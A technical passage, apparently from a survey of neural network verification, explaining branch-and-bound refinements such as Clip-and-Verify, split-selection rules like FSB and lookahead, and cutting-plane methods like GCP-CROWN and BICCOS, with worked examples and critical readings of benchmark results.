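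The pool of subproblems also takes memory. Base has 3,172 ReLUs, so a subproblem that stored its own l, u and one α per neuron in 32-bit numbers would need about 38 kilobytes. A 24 GB card could hold about 630,000 of these and nothing else. If the search discarded nothing, the pool would grow by half of the 2,250 children produced per second, or about four million in an hour. Leaving l and u unchanged also saves memory, because all subproblems can share one copy and record only their splits. The MathWorks interface has an option to share some of the α variables, which saves memory but loosens the bounds.

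Batching also wastes computation when children need different numbers of gradient steps. All the children in a batch take their steps together, so a child whose lower bound turns positive after two steps can stay in the batch until the round ends. If the round continued until every child stopped improving, one slow child could hold up two thousand others. A fixed number of steps limits the waiting, but some children then return to the pool when a few more steps would have proved them. The search splits each of these children and must bound two new subproblems instead of one.

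### Clip-and-Verify

Every pass of the search produces linear bounds, which the loop above uses once and discards. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, stores these bounds, turns them into constraints on the input, and uses them to tighten l and u with the two clipping routines described earlier. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box, and *complete clipping* tightens the bounds of individual neurons. Clip-and-Verify became part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2025 competition.

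Relaxed clipping needs only one formula. Suppose that every input still in question satisfies a·x + c ≤ 0, and let m_j be the smallest value that a_j·x_j takes in the box. Then for each coordinate i,

a_i·x_i ≤ −c − (the sum of m_j over all j other than i).

Dividing by a_i gives a new upper limit on x_i if a_i is positive and a new lower limit if it is negative. With several constraints, the routine applies each one to the original box in parallel and keeps the tightest limits. If any variable's lower limit ends up above its upper limit, the subproblem is empty and the search discards it.

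When the search splits the input box, the constraint comes from the final bound. The backward pass on network B gave f(x) ≥ 0.5 − x1 and a minimum of −0.5, which proves nothing about the square as a whole. But the bound is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so that part needs no further work. Clipping leaves the box with x1 between 0.5 and 1. On this box z1 and z2 both range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, and their upper lines become ẑ ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. A second pass gives

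f(x) ≥ 2.5 − 0.8·(z1 + z2) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6·x1,

which is at least 0.1. This proves the property without a single split, although no choice of slopes could do so on the full square.

In the full algorithm, each round of the input search then runs as follows.

1. Bound every box in the batch, using complete clipping to tighten unstable neurons with the constraints that the box carries.
2. Discard the boxes with a positive bound.
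3. Cut each remaining box in half along one coordinate.
4. Shrink each half with the linear output bound of its parent.
5. Return the halves to the pool, together with that bound as a constraint.

Clipping comes after the cut because a constraint can remove more from a half than from the whole region. For example, clipping with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 leaves the full square unchanged. After a cut at x1 = 0, points in the half with negative x1 must have x2 ≥ 0, so clipping removes the part of that half where x2 is negative.

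When the search splits neurons, the splits supply the constraints, and relaxed clipping applies them to every subproblem. Complete clipping runs only on the neurons that score highest under a version of the BaBSR rule, because running it on every neuron in a large network would take too long.

Zhou and colleagues tested the input search on three competition benchmarks: lsnc (stability of neural network controllers), acasxu (collision-avoidance networks), and nn4sys (networks for computer systems). The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the instances that each version verified.

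| Version | lsnc | acasxu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping before the cut | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s |
| Relaxed clipping after the cut | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

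The paper's advertised 96 percent reduction in subproblems comes from complete clipping on lsnc, where running time fell by a much smaller percentage. The search without clipping handled about 1.2 million subproblems per second there, and complete clipping cut this to about 63,000. On nn4sys, complete clipping examined 7 percent fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2.4 times as long. Relaxed clipping was the safer choice because it reduced both subproblems and running time on all three benchmarks. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition report, so comparing the two clipping versions is more reliable than comparing either with the unclipped search. Clipping verified one more instance on acasxu and no more on the other two benchmarks.

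On harder problems, complete clipping saved more time than its extra computation took. One task was to verify the stability of a controller for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone. The search without clipping had not finished after three days, while relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. When the task covered a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished within the time limit, after 29 hours.

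The gains were smaller with neuron splits. On the same hardware, adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of verified instances from 20 to 22 on the oval22 benchmark, from 60 to 63 on a set of CIFAR-10 residual networks, from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. On CNN-A-Adv, an older adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, verified accuracy stayed at 45.5 percent, but the average time per verified image fell from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds.

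## Choosing which neuron to split

The search has to pick one unstable neuron to split in each open subproblem, and a bad pick can double the remaining work. The proof of network B, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), took two splits and five subproblems: the whole square (lower bound −0.5), the half with z1 ≤ 0 (0.5), the half with z1 ≥ 0 (−0.5), and the two parts of that half after splitting on z2 (0.5 each).

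Starting with z2 would work equally well, because the network is symmetric in the two neurons. If we add a third input x3, also between −1 and 1, and add 0.1·ReLU(x3) to the output, the true minimum is still 0.5 and the first bound is still −0.5, but there is a third unstable neuron to choose. If the verifier splits this neuron first, both halves still have a bound of −0.5, even with the best slopes and multipliers. Each half then needs the same five-node tree as before, so the verifier has to bound 11 subproblems instead of 5. With ten such neurons, all split first, it would have to bound 6,143.

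The search can close a subproblem only after it has proved both halves, and the bound for the whole is the smaller of the two halves' bounds. But judging a split by its worse child can mislead a rule that looks only one level ahead. Splitting z1 and splitting x3 both leave a worse child with a bound of −0.5, but only splitting z1 proves the other child outright, and the next split then proves the worse one.

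Full strong branching, as it is called in integer programming, bounds both halves of the split for every unstable neuron and picks the neuron with the best result. On the Base network, this could require more than 6,000 extra bounds for a single decision, so practical rules estimate most of them.

### BaBSR: one pass for all neurons

Bunel and colleagues introduced the cheapest widely used estimate, BaBSR. (The name first meant their whole LP-based search, and later papers also use it for the rule alone.) It runs one backward pass in which both lines of every unstable ReLU have the slope s = u/(u − l). The pass gives each neuron a coefficient A, as in CROWN. Let b be the neuron's bias and h = −u·l/(u − l) the height of its upper line at z = 0. The rule estimates how much a split would raise the constant part of the bound:

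- gain if z ≥ 0: (1 − s)·A·b + h·max(0, −A)
- gain if z ≤ 0: −s·A·b + h·max(0, −A)

The score is the absolute value of the smaller gain, and the search splits the neuron with the highest score. The term with h appears only when A is negative, because the pass uses the upper line, whose intercept lowers the bound, only in that case. In the extended network B, z1 and z2 have A = −1, b = 0 and h = 1, so both score 1. The neuron on x3 has a positive coefficient and no bias, so it scores 0 and BaBSR avoids that useless split.

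The same pass produces all the scores, however many unstable neurons there are, but the estimate ignores how a split changes the coefficients further back. For f(x) = −ReLU(x + 0.5) with x between −1 and 1, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, and the formulas give gains of 0.25 for the active half and 0.75 for the inactive half. The bound is −1.5 before the split. It stays there in the active half and rises to 0 in the inactive half, so the true gains are 0 and 1.5.

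Bunel and colleagues found the estimate weakest when neurons in a layer are strongly correlated. Splitting one neuron then changes its neighbours' bounds a lot, but the formula assumes those bounds stay fixed. On synthetic networks built to have this property, BaBSR was among the worst of their neuron-splitting methods, and a MIP solver beat all of them. Bunel and colleagues also suspected that the scores become less reliable deep in the search. On a small MNIST network, BaBSR was well ahead of the MIP solver on easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest ones. When every score is small, the rule needs a fallback, and the version De Palma and colleagues describe then ranks neurons by h·max(0, −A) alone.

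### FSB: testing a shortlist

Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced with BaDNB, uses scores like these only to draw up a shortlist. From each layer it takes the neuron with the highest main score and the one with the highest fallback score. It then bounds both halves for every candidate, using the better of CROWN and the similar method of Wong and Kolter, and picks the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound:

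choice = the neuron d that maximizes min(bound of d's active half, bound of d's inactive half).

Base has three ReLU layers, so the shortlist has at most six neurons and the rule bounds at most 12 halves. Deep has five ReLU layers, so its shortlist has at most ten neurons.

De Palma and colleagues also changed the main score, replacing a maximum in their form of the BaBSR formula with a minimum. They say this favours splits that help both children, but the new score is the size of the larger estimated gain (0.75 instead of 0.25 in the example above), which suggests the opposite. FSB does the balancing in its second stage, where it compares the worse halves directly.

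Their test changed only the split rule and used Lagrangian decomposition for bounding throughout. It used the three CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier comparisons, with a one-hour limit per property. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the average number of subproblems in brackets.

| Split rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 (146,700) | 524 (67,496) | 234 (15,443) |
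| BaBSR with the changed score | 704 (125,989) | 300 (38,477) | 256 (13,573) |
| Graph neural network | 634 (92,904) | 275 (25,337) | 88 (3,959) |
| FSB | 546 (85,434) | 247 (20,324) | 32 (1,702) |

FSB was fastest on all three networks and examined the fewest subproblems. Computing the extra bounds took negligible time, because the decomposition method already runs many steps per subproblem. The changed score alone helped on Base and Wide but slowed the search on Deep, even though it reduced the number of subproblems there. With that score, the search tended to split neurons in earlier layers, and it recomputed the intermediate bounds of all later layers after each split.

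Lu and Kumar trained the graph neural network in the third row to imitate strong branching, using the structure of the network under verification as input. If its choice turns out badly, the search falls back on BaBSR. De Palma and colleagues retrained it for their bounding method, and it clearly beat BaBSR, but FSB did better without any training. A learned rule tends to depend on the kind of networks and properties it was trained on, which makes it a poor fit for a general tool.

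In β-CROWN the saving on Base was larger. Wang and colleagues found that replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average number of subproblems from about 509,600 to 208,018 and the average time from 226 seconds to 118. Three fewer one-hour timeouts in 100 properties would lower the average time by the same 108 seconds, so FSB's benefit on Base came mostly from a few hard properties. On Deep the search was already so short that a fivefold cut in subproblems saved less than half a second.

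### Looking two splits ahead

FSB judges a split by its immediate children, which works poorly on the extended network B. Even with the tightest possible bounds, splitting any of the three neurons gives a worse child with a bound of −0.5. The choice only makes a difference after a second split. Splitting z1 and then z2 verifies every subproblem, while splitting x3 and then z1 leaves a subproblem at −0.5 on each side.

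Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a general rule in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, borrowing from solvers for logic problems and integer programs. For each neuron on a shortlist, the verifier simulates the split, uses a faster rule to choose the next neuron in each half, and simulates those splits too. It then combines the results into one score, restores its original state and makes the split with the best score. FSB is the special case that looks one level ahead at every decision. Davis and colleagues look two levels ahead, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad split creates the most extra work.

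In α,β-CROWN, lookahead chooses the splits in the first five rounds and FSB takes over afterwards. BaBSR supplies a shortlist of 15 neurons. If S₀ is a neuron's immediate score and S₊ and S₋ are the scores of the follow-up splits in its two halves, the combined score is

S₀ + 0.5·(S₊·S₋)/(S₊ + S₋ + 1).

For a given sum, the fraction is larger when the two scores are closer together. Scores of 5 and 5 give 25/11, or about 2.3, while 9 and 1 give 9/11, or about 0.8.

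Davis and colleagues compared this with plain FSB using the same version of α,β-CROWN, the same hardware and the same time limits of 200 to 450 seconds. The table covers only instances that a search proved, and excludes those that an attack or the first bounds had already settled.

| Network | Solved, FSB | Solved, lookahead | Seconds, FSB | Seconds, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 90 | 23.3 | 19.6 |
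| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.5 | 64.3 |
| CNN-A-Mix (CIFAR-10) | 32 | 32 | 19.1 | 15.1 |
| CNN-B-Adv (CIFAR-10) | 47 | 47 | 19.8 | 16.5 |
| CNN-A-Adv (MNIST) | 107 | 107 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.1 | 22.7 |

The average time fell on every network, by 7.5 to 21.9 percent. The paper reports reductions of 15.4 to 24.3 percent, but these do not match its own times. The times include the simulated splits, so the speedup already accounts for their overhead. The number of proofs rose only from 411 to 413. Davis and colleagues give no subproblem counts for α,β-CROWN, so it is unclear how much smaller the trees became.

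Most of the gain seems to come from the first decision. With lookahead in only one round, the average time was already 11.9 seconds on CNN-A-Adv and 16.2 seconds on CNN-A-Mix. Ten rounds were slower than five on CNN-A-Adv and TinyImageNet.

The paper's headline figure, up to 57 percent more solved instances, comes from a different verifier, Marabou, which runs on a CPU and was developed by some of the researchers behind Reluplex. Marabou's version of lookahead scores a split by how many other neurons become stable in each half. Each instance had a 30-minute time limit. On NAP, a benchmark whose input regions are defined by activation patterns, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47 of 235 with BaBSR as the underlying rule. Changing one depth setting from 5 to either 4 or 6 reduced the number solved to 36, so much of that gain depends on a favourable setting. With Marabou's own rule,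 pseudo-impact, lookahead solved 24 NAP instances instead of 19 and 94 of 120 nn4sys instances instead of 82. On four MNIST networks, the change ranged from 3 fewer to 11 more solved instances out of 500.

The lookahead simulation can slow down verification on easy instances and speed it up on hard ones. One easy NAP instance went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent on lookahead. One hard nn4sys instance went from 538 seconds to 66, including 7 seconds of lookahead.

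Simulated splits can also tighten bounds for the original subproblem. Suppose a neuron has a lower bound of l = −1, but the bound is 0.2 in one half of a simulated split and 0.4 in the other. Every input lies in one of the halves, so the neuron is always active and l can rise to 0.2, whether or not the search makes that split. Marabou uses this technique, which cut its average time on nn4sys from 148 to 115 seconds.

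Davis and colleagues left it out of α,β-CROWN, arguing that it would be unsound there because CROWN's bounds can get looser when the intermediate bounds tighten. That objection seems too strong, because a loose bound is still valid, so the smaller of the two halves' lower bounds always holds for the whole. If it is worse than the old l, the verifier can keep the old one.

### E-Globe: following a likely minimum

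An input where f is already low can also help in choosing a neuron. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) pairs β-CROWN's lower bounds with a nonlinear solver that searches for such an input. The solver represents each unstable ReLU exactly by writing z = p − q and ẑ = p, where p and q are nonnegative and their product is 0. Any solution corresponds to a real input, so the value of f there is a valid upper bound on the minimum. The solution also gives an activation pattern, which lists the neurons that are active at that input.

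The split rule adds a term for agreement with that pattern to FSB's score:

score = FSB score + λ·(share of unstable neurons whose phase matches the pattern).

With λ = 0 the rule is plain FSB, the baseline. The test used a single CIFAR-10 instance that took a MIP solver more than 2,000 seconds. The lower bound rose faster with the extra term, clearly so after about 200 rounds, and λ = 0.1 worked best.

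This is much weaker evidence than the lookahead results, because it covers one instance and compares the bounds at equal numbers of rounds, not at equal time. The nonlinear solver took up to 30 seconds on CIFAR-10 instances with fewer than about 180 unstable neurons. Li and colleagues recommend running it about as long as β-CROWN between solves, so it uses about half the time if the two take turns. The solver also looks for counterexamples, so that time is not all overhead, but the test does not show that the split rule makes verification faster.

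Another problem with the rule as written is that the added term mainly ranks subproblems, because splitting a neuron produces one half that matches the pattern at that neuron and one that does not. Exploring the most dangerous subproblem first can reveal a counterexample sooner, but the order matters less for a proof, which has to close every subproblem. The printed algorithm also updates the overall lower bound with the larger of the children's bounds, although only the smaller one holds for both. If the code does the same, the plotted curves are not valid lower bounds for the whole instance.

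### Splitting the input region

For networks with few inputs, the search can split the input box instead of the neurons. In network B, cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives a bound of 1.17 for the left half and −0.17 for the right. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof with five subproblems. Both halves of the first cut improved on −0.5 because a smaller box tightens every neuron's bounds, while a neuron split is sure to tighten only the split neuron's bounds. The halves of a box are never empty, so the search does not have to detect contradictions.

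The choice of coordinate also matters, since a cut at x2 = 0 leaves both halves with a bound of −0.17 and proves neither. Bunel and colleagues tried two rules. The first cuts the longest side. The second computes a quick bound for both halves along every coordinate and picks the coordinate whose worse half has the highest bound. In this example the second rule scores x1 and x2 equally, because the worse half has a bound of −0.17 either way. But on a sample of 20 collision-avoidance properties, it needed about a tenth as many subproblems as the first.

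Input splitting did very well on those ACAS networks, which have only five inputs. With the second rule it settled 98.4 percent of the 188 properties within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3 percent in two hours. Some of that lead came from using a faster LP solver and recomputing the intermediate bounds for each box. With the same tight bounds, splitting the first unstable neuron found did almost as well as cutting the longest side.

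Input splitting loses its advantage as the number of inputs grows. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box produces 32 boxes, but halving the range of all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would produce about 10²³⁶. Splitting one pixel's range barely changes any neuron, and testing every coordinate would take 1,568 bounds per decision, compared with ten for ACAS. On an MNIST network, input splitting settled some easy properties but was far behind a MIP solver.

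Input splitting can underperform neuron splitting even when a network has few inputs. On the synthetic networks with strongly correlated neurons, which had between 5 and 25 inputs, both input-splitting rules did worse than every neuron-splitting method that Bunel and colleagues tried.

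## Adding cutting planes to bound propagation

Even with the best choice of splits, the search needs five subproblems to prove network B, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). One extra inequality proves it without any split. The two ReLUs never add up to more than 2 on the square, so

ẑ1 + ẑ2 ≤ 2

holds for every input in C. The triangle relaxations allow more, because at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 they let each ReLU reach 1.5, for a sum of 3. The inequality is a *cutting plane*, or cut. It removes part of the relaxation without removing any real input.

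A cut can enter the bound in the same way as a split. The verifier gives it a multiplier θ ≥ 0 and adds θ·(ẑ1 + ẑ2 − 2) to f. This term is never positive for a real input, so the result is still a lower bound:

f(x) ≥ 2.5 − 2θ − (1 − θ)(ẑ1 + ẑ2).

When θ ≤ 1, the pass replaces each ẑ with its upper line, z/2 + 1, and gets 0.5 − (1 − θ)·x1. The minimum of this expression over the square is θ − 0.5. At θ = 1 the ReLU terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, which is the true minimum.

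The cut gets past the convex relaxation barrier because it constrains two neurons together. But it is the statement f ≥ 0.5 rearranged, so proving the cut valid also proves the property. In practice, a verifier needs a way to find valid cuts that takes less time than a full proof.

### Cuts in the backward pass

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended β-CROWN to accept any linear inequality. Their method, GCP-CROWN, takes cuts of the form

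h·z + g·ẑ + q·δ ≤ d,

where h, g and q have one coefficient per neuron and can cover several layers at once. Here δ is the phase variable from the MIP encoding, relaxed to any value from 0 to 1. The triangle relaxation eliminates δ, but GCP-CROWN keeps it because the standard cuts of integer programming constrain the whole-number variables.

Each cut has its own multiplier θ, and the backward pass changes at every ReLU layer:

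1. Add θ·g to the coefficients of the post-activations ẑ.
2. Replace each neuron's ẑ and δ with a line in z.
3. Add θ·h to the coefficients of z, then continue through the weights.

The constant also falls by θ·d. With many cuts, each of these terms is a sum over all of them.

The replacement in step 2 is the new part. Suppose that ẑ has the coefficient −a, with a > 0, and that the cuts have given δ the coefficient c. The MIP encoding has two upper limits, ẑ ≤ u·δ and ẑ ≤ z − l·(1 − δ). The pass combines them with weights a − π and π, and chooses π so that δ cancels:

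π = (a·u − c)/(u − l),  which gives  −a·ẑ + c·δ ≥ −π·(z − l).

If c = 0, this is the top side of the triangle, as in CROWN. A positive c reduces π, so the neuron lowers the bound by less. If the formula gives a π below 0, the pass uses 0 instead. If it gives a π above a, the pass uses a and adds c to the constant. The theorem in the paper has +c where the derivation gives −c. If ẑ has a positive coefficient, the pass uses the slope α as before.

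The bound computation uses only matrix products and arithmetic on separate neurons, so it runs on the GPU in batches. The subproblems share one copy of the cuts, but each has its own multipliers, which gradient ascent adjusts together with the slopes. A split is a cut that involves only one variable, −z ≤ 0 or z ≤ 0, so with no other cuts GCP-CROWN is the same as β-CROWN.

The best α and β in β-CROWN give the LP's value, but Zhang and colleagues note that their pass may give a weaker bound than the LP with cuts, because it fixes the weights on the upper limits by formula. For example, suppose f(x) = 0.5 − x on the interval from −1 to 1, and a neuron with pre-activation x has no effect on the output. The cut δ ≤ 0 forces x ≤ ẑ ≤ u·δ ≤ 0, so the LP's minimum is 0.5. The pass returns −0.5 for every θ, because it never combines a lower and an upper limit on the same neuron.

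### Cuts from a MIP solver

The idea of borrowing cuts from a MIP solver came from a baseline that did surprisingly well. Zhang and colleagues gave the solver Gurobi the tight intermediate bounds from α-CROWN, and it verified 15 of the 30 instances in oval21, a 2021 competition benchmark. The best tools in that competition had verified 11. Gurobi needed little branching because the cuts it generated before the search were strong.

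GCP-CROWN runs a MIP solver, CPLEX, on the CPU while the GPU runs the search. It uses CPLEX because Gurobi cannot export its cuts. Zhang and colleagues turned off the solver's branching so that it only generates cuts, and they start one solver process for each wrong label. In every round, the search collects any new cuts and applies them to all later subproblems. This is sound because the solver derives the cuts for the original instance, before any splits. If no cuts arrive, the search continues as β-CROWN.

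Cuts get stronger the longer the solver runs, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the search order. When more subproblems are open than fit in a batch, the search starts with those that have the highest lower bounds and leaves the harder ones until better cuts are available.

The table compares average time, subproblems and timeouts on oval20, the earlier test set for Base, Wide and Deep.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
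|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 208,018, 3% | 78 s, 116,913, 2% | 5.7 s, 41, 0% |
| Gurobi with α-CROWN's bounds | 336 s, 8,523, 3% | 204 s, 2,030, 0% | 77 s, 1,364, 0% |
| GCP-CROWN with cplex cuts | 4.1 s, 2,581, 0% | 3.0 s, 2,095, 0% | 3.9 s, 111, 0% |

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to settle all 300 properties. β-CROWN had already settled 97 of the 100 Base properties in about 10 seconds each. The cuts roughly halved the time on ordinary instances, but their main benefit was settling the last three. On Deep, the cuts did not reduce the number of subproblems.

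On oval21, GCP-CROWN verified 23 instances according to the paper's table and 22 according to its text. An attack had found counterexamples for three of the 30 instances, so at most 27 could be verified. The competition tools ran on different hardware, but that is unlikely to explain a doubling from 11. On a set of 72 residual-network instances, the gain was smaller, from 58 to 63, and Gurobi with α-CROWN's bounds verified only 46.

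Zhang and colleagues also examined the cuts for the 39 hardest oval21 properties. The solver produced 65,647 cuts, between 318 and 4,162 per property. Every cut contained at least one phase variable, and all but 346 involved more than one layer. Without splits, the cuts raised the average lower bound of −2.54 by 0.51 and proved four properties. The other 35 still needed a search, and the cuts helped there because every subproblem started from a tighter relaxation.

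GCP-CROWN depends on a MIP solver that can handle the network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* tested it on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with up to about 30 million parameters. On these networks, cplex could not solve even the first LP within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts. GCP-CROWN verified 119 CIFAR-100 instances and 134 TinyImageNet instances, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN, and took a few seconds longer on average.

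### Cuts from proved subproblems

BICCOS, the method that the same paper introduces, takes its cuts from the search and needs no MIP solver. Whenever the search proves a subproblem, it has learned that no counterexample has that combination of phases. In network B, the subproblem with both neurons active has a lower bound of 0.5, so any counterexample must satisfy

δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1.

For a proved subproblem with k splits, at most k − 1 of those phases can occur together in a counterexample. If P is the set of neurons that the subproblem assumes active and N the set that it assumes inactive, the cut is

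(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over N) ≤ |P| − 1.

This cut can prove network B without splits. Both neurons have a = 1, c = θ, u = 2 and l = −2, so π = (2 − θ)/4. The pass gives a minimum of −0.5 + θ/2, which reaches 0.5 at θ = 2. The same result follows from the encoding, since ẑ1 + ẑ2 ≤ 2·δ1 + 2·δ2 ≤ 2.

Unlike CPLEX's cuts, this cut removes real inputs. Both neurons are active at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where f is 0.5, and the cut excludes this point because it is not a counterexample. A bound computed with such cuts therefore holds only for the inputs that remain. This bound is enough for a proof, but a verifier that stops early and reports a lower bound for the whole region must also include the bounds of the subproblems it has already proved.

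GCP-CROWN also needed an extension, because a split fixes δ at 0 or 1 in some subproblems and not in others. Since rewriting every cut for every subproblem would take too long, BICCOS keeps one shared set of cuts and adjusts the bound propagation pass. A neuron split as active adds its coefficient c to the constant, and one split as inactive adds nothing.

### Making the cuts shorter

A cut of this kind has no effect in the search that produced it, because every other subproblem already satisfies it. A split on some neuron separates each of them from the proved subproblem, with the neuron active in one and inactive in the other. Adding δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 at the start would prove network B without any splits, but the search finds this cut only after making two.

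BICCOS gets around this by removing splits that the proof did not need. In the extended network B, with 0.1·ReLU(x3) added to the output, suppose the search splits on x3 first. In the half with x3 ≤ 0, the verifier later proves the subproblem with z1 and z2 active, which gives the cut δ1 + δ2 − δ3 ≤ 1. In the other half, δ3 = 1, so this cut rules out nothing. If the verifier recomputes the subproblem's bound without the assumption about x3, it is still 0.5. The verifier can therefore use the shorter cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, which proves the other half immediately.

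With ten such irrelevant neurons, all split first, the search without cuts needed 6,143 subproblems. If a depth-first search found the short cut at the end of its first path, it would need only 25 subproblems, plus 11 bound computations to check the cut and apply it to the subproblems left open on that path.

BICCOS uses a heuristic to choose which splits to drop. It keeps every split with a positive multiplier. Among the rest, it drops those that raised the lower bound least when the search made them, then bounds the reduced subproblem to check that the proof still works. This can fail in the example, where the splits on x3 and z1 both left the bound at −0.5 and both multipliers can be 0. The heuristic then ranks the two splits equally, even though the proof fails without the split on z1.

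In the experiments, BICCOS tried one round of dropping per proved subproblem, only during the first 40 iterations of the search, with the threshold set to remove about half of the candidates. It also merges pairs of cuts where it can. For example, adding δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0 gives 2·δ1 ≤ 1, so neuron 1 must be inactive.

BICCOS makes two more changes to get shorter cuts. It searches the subproblems nearest the root first, because they have the fewest splits. Before the main search, it can grow several shallow trees with different first splits. A cut from one tree can help in another, where the same neurons have not yet been split in the same way. After a few rounds, BICCOS keeps the tree it has expanded most often and the cuts from all the trees, and discards the rest.

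### What the cuts gained

The BICCOS experiments included reruns of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on the same machine, which had an Nvidia H100 GPU. The table gives the percentage of instances verified. Whether the default version of BICCOS adds the multi-tree search and CPLEX's cuts depends on network size. The last column gives the upper limit on the percentage verified, set by attacks.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, own cuts only | BICCOS, default | Limit |
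|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv (MNIST) | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CNN-A-Adv (CIFAR-10) | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix (CIFAR-10) | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv (CIFAR-10) | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

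The cuts from the search helped on every benchmark, including the large networks that CPLEX could not handle, where they verified 6 and 5 more instances out of 200. On the small oval22 networks, CPLEX's cuts verified 25 of 30 instances, compared with 22 for the cuts from the search and 26 for both kinds together. On the MNIST network, BICCOS verified every image that the attack had not broken.

Clip-and-Verify later verified one more instance than BICCOS on CIFAR-100 and the same number on TinyImageNet. The two methods reuse information from the search in quite different ways but gave almost the same gain, and both left more than 40 CIFAR-100 instances unsettled.

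The multi-tree search contributed little. The BICCOS paper says the search raised verified accuracy on CNN-B-Adv to 54.5 percent, but its table lists 52.5 percent for the version that adds only the multi-tree search, half a percentage point above the version without it. Across the table's ten benchmarks, the search raised the result by half a point on two, lowered it on four and left it unchanged on four.

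### Multi-neuron relaxations

A *multi-neuron relaxation* also constrains several neurons together, but it comes from the geometry of the network rather than from integer programming or the search. In network B, x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, so (z1, z2) lies in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The maximum of ẑ1 + ẑ2 on that diamond is 2, which gives the cut from the start of this section. Finding this cut requires only the joint range of two neurons in one layer.

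The 2022 verifier MN-BaB uses constraints of this type inside branch and bound. Zhang and colleagues describe them as a restricted form of cut, because each inequality contains only the pre- and post-activations of a few neurons in the same layer and no phase variables. Most coefficients in each constraint are zero, so it adds little computation to the bound propagation pass.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a competing group, MN-BaB verified 10 of the 30 oval21 instances. On CNN-A-Mix, it verified 35 percent of the images in an average of 140 seconds, while β-CROWN verified 41.5 percent in an average of 50 seconds. In the 2022 competition, MN-BaB verified 19 of 30 instances on that year's oval benchmark, second to α,β-CROWN, which verified 25.

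Zhang and colleagues observe that CPLEX rarely produces single-layer cuts, and take this as a sign that such constraints are not enough in general. This is weak evidence, because the cuts a general-purpose solver produces don't show how much a good single-layer constraint could tighten the bound.

Computing joint constraints for all neurons takes a long time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small subset and use single-neuron relaxations for the rest. They choose the subset with the rules that other verifiers use for splitting, since those rules favor neurons whose own relaxations are too loose. The method tightens the neurons' bounds and can run before the first split, when there are no proved subproblems to learn from. In the CPU verifier Marabou, it solved 49 percent more instances than the basic version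 on fully connected MNIST networks and took 17 percent less time. It has not yet been compared with a GPU verifier, where splitting takes far less time and a tighter starting bound may be worth less.

### Conflict clauses

Some verifiers, such as NeuralSAT (2023), treat neuron phases as true-or-false variables and search with techniques from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. When these verifiers rule out a combination of phases, they record it as a *conflict clause*. For example, after proving the subproblem of network B in which both neurons are active, the verifier records the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive".

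This clause is equivalent to the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, but the two act at different times. A clause has an effect only when a subproblem has fixed all but one of its phases, and it then forces the last one. In a new search on network B, the clause does nothing at the root. Once the search assumes z1 ≥ 0, the clause forces z2 ≤ 0, and the verifier can skip the subproblem with both neurons active. The cut raises the bound at the root, before any split, while the phase variables are still fractional. The clause's one advantage is that checking it takes no gradient steps, while a cut helps only once its multiplier is large enough.

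Clauses also have no effect in the part of the tree that produced them unless the verifier shortens them, for the same reason as cuts. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses them in the next search on the same network, where they do help. A clause stays valid if the new problem's input region and set of forbidden outputs are each contained in the old problem's, because a combination that was impossible in the larger problem is also impossible in the smaller one.

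One use is to find the largest ε at which an image's label is provably stable, which requires solving a series of instances with different values of ε. Clauses learned at one ε carry over to smaller values but not to larger ones. If the verifier succeeds and moves on to a larger ε, it therefore cannot reuse the clauses from that run, only those from earlier runs at even larger values.

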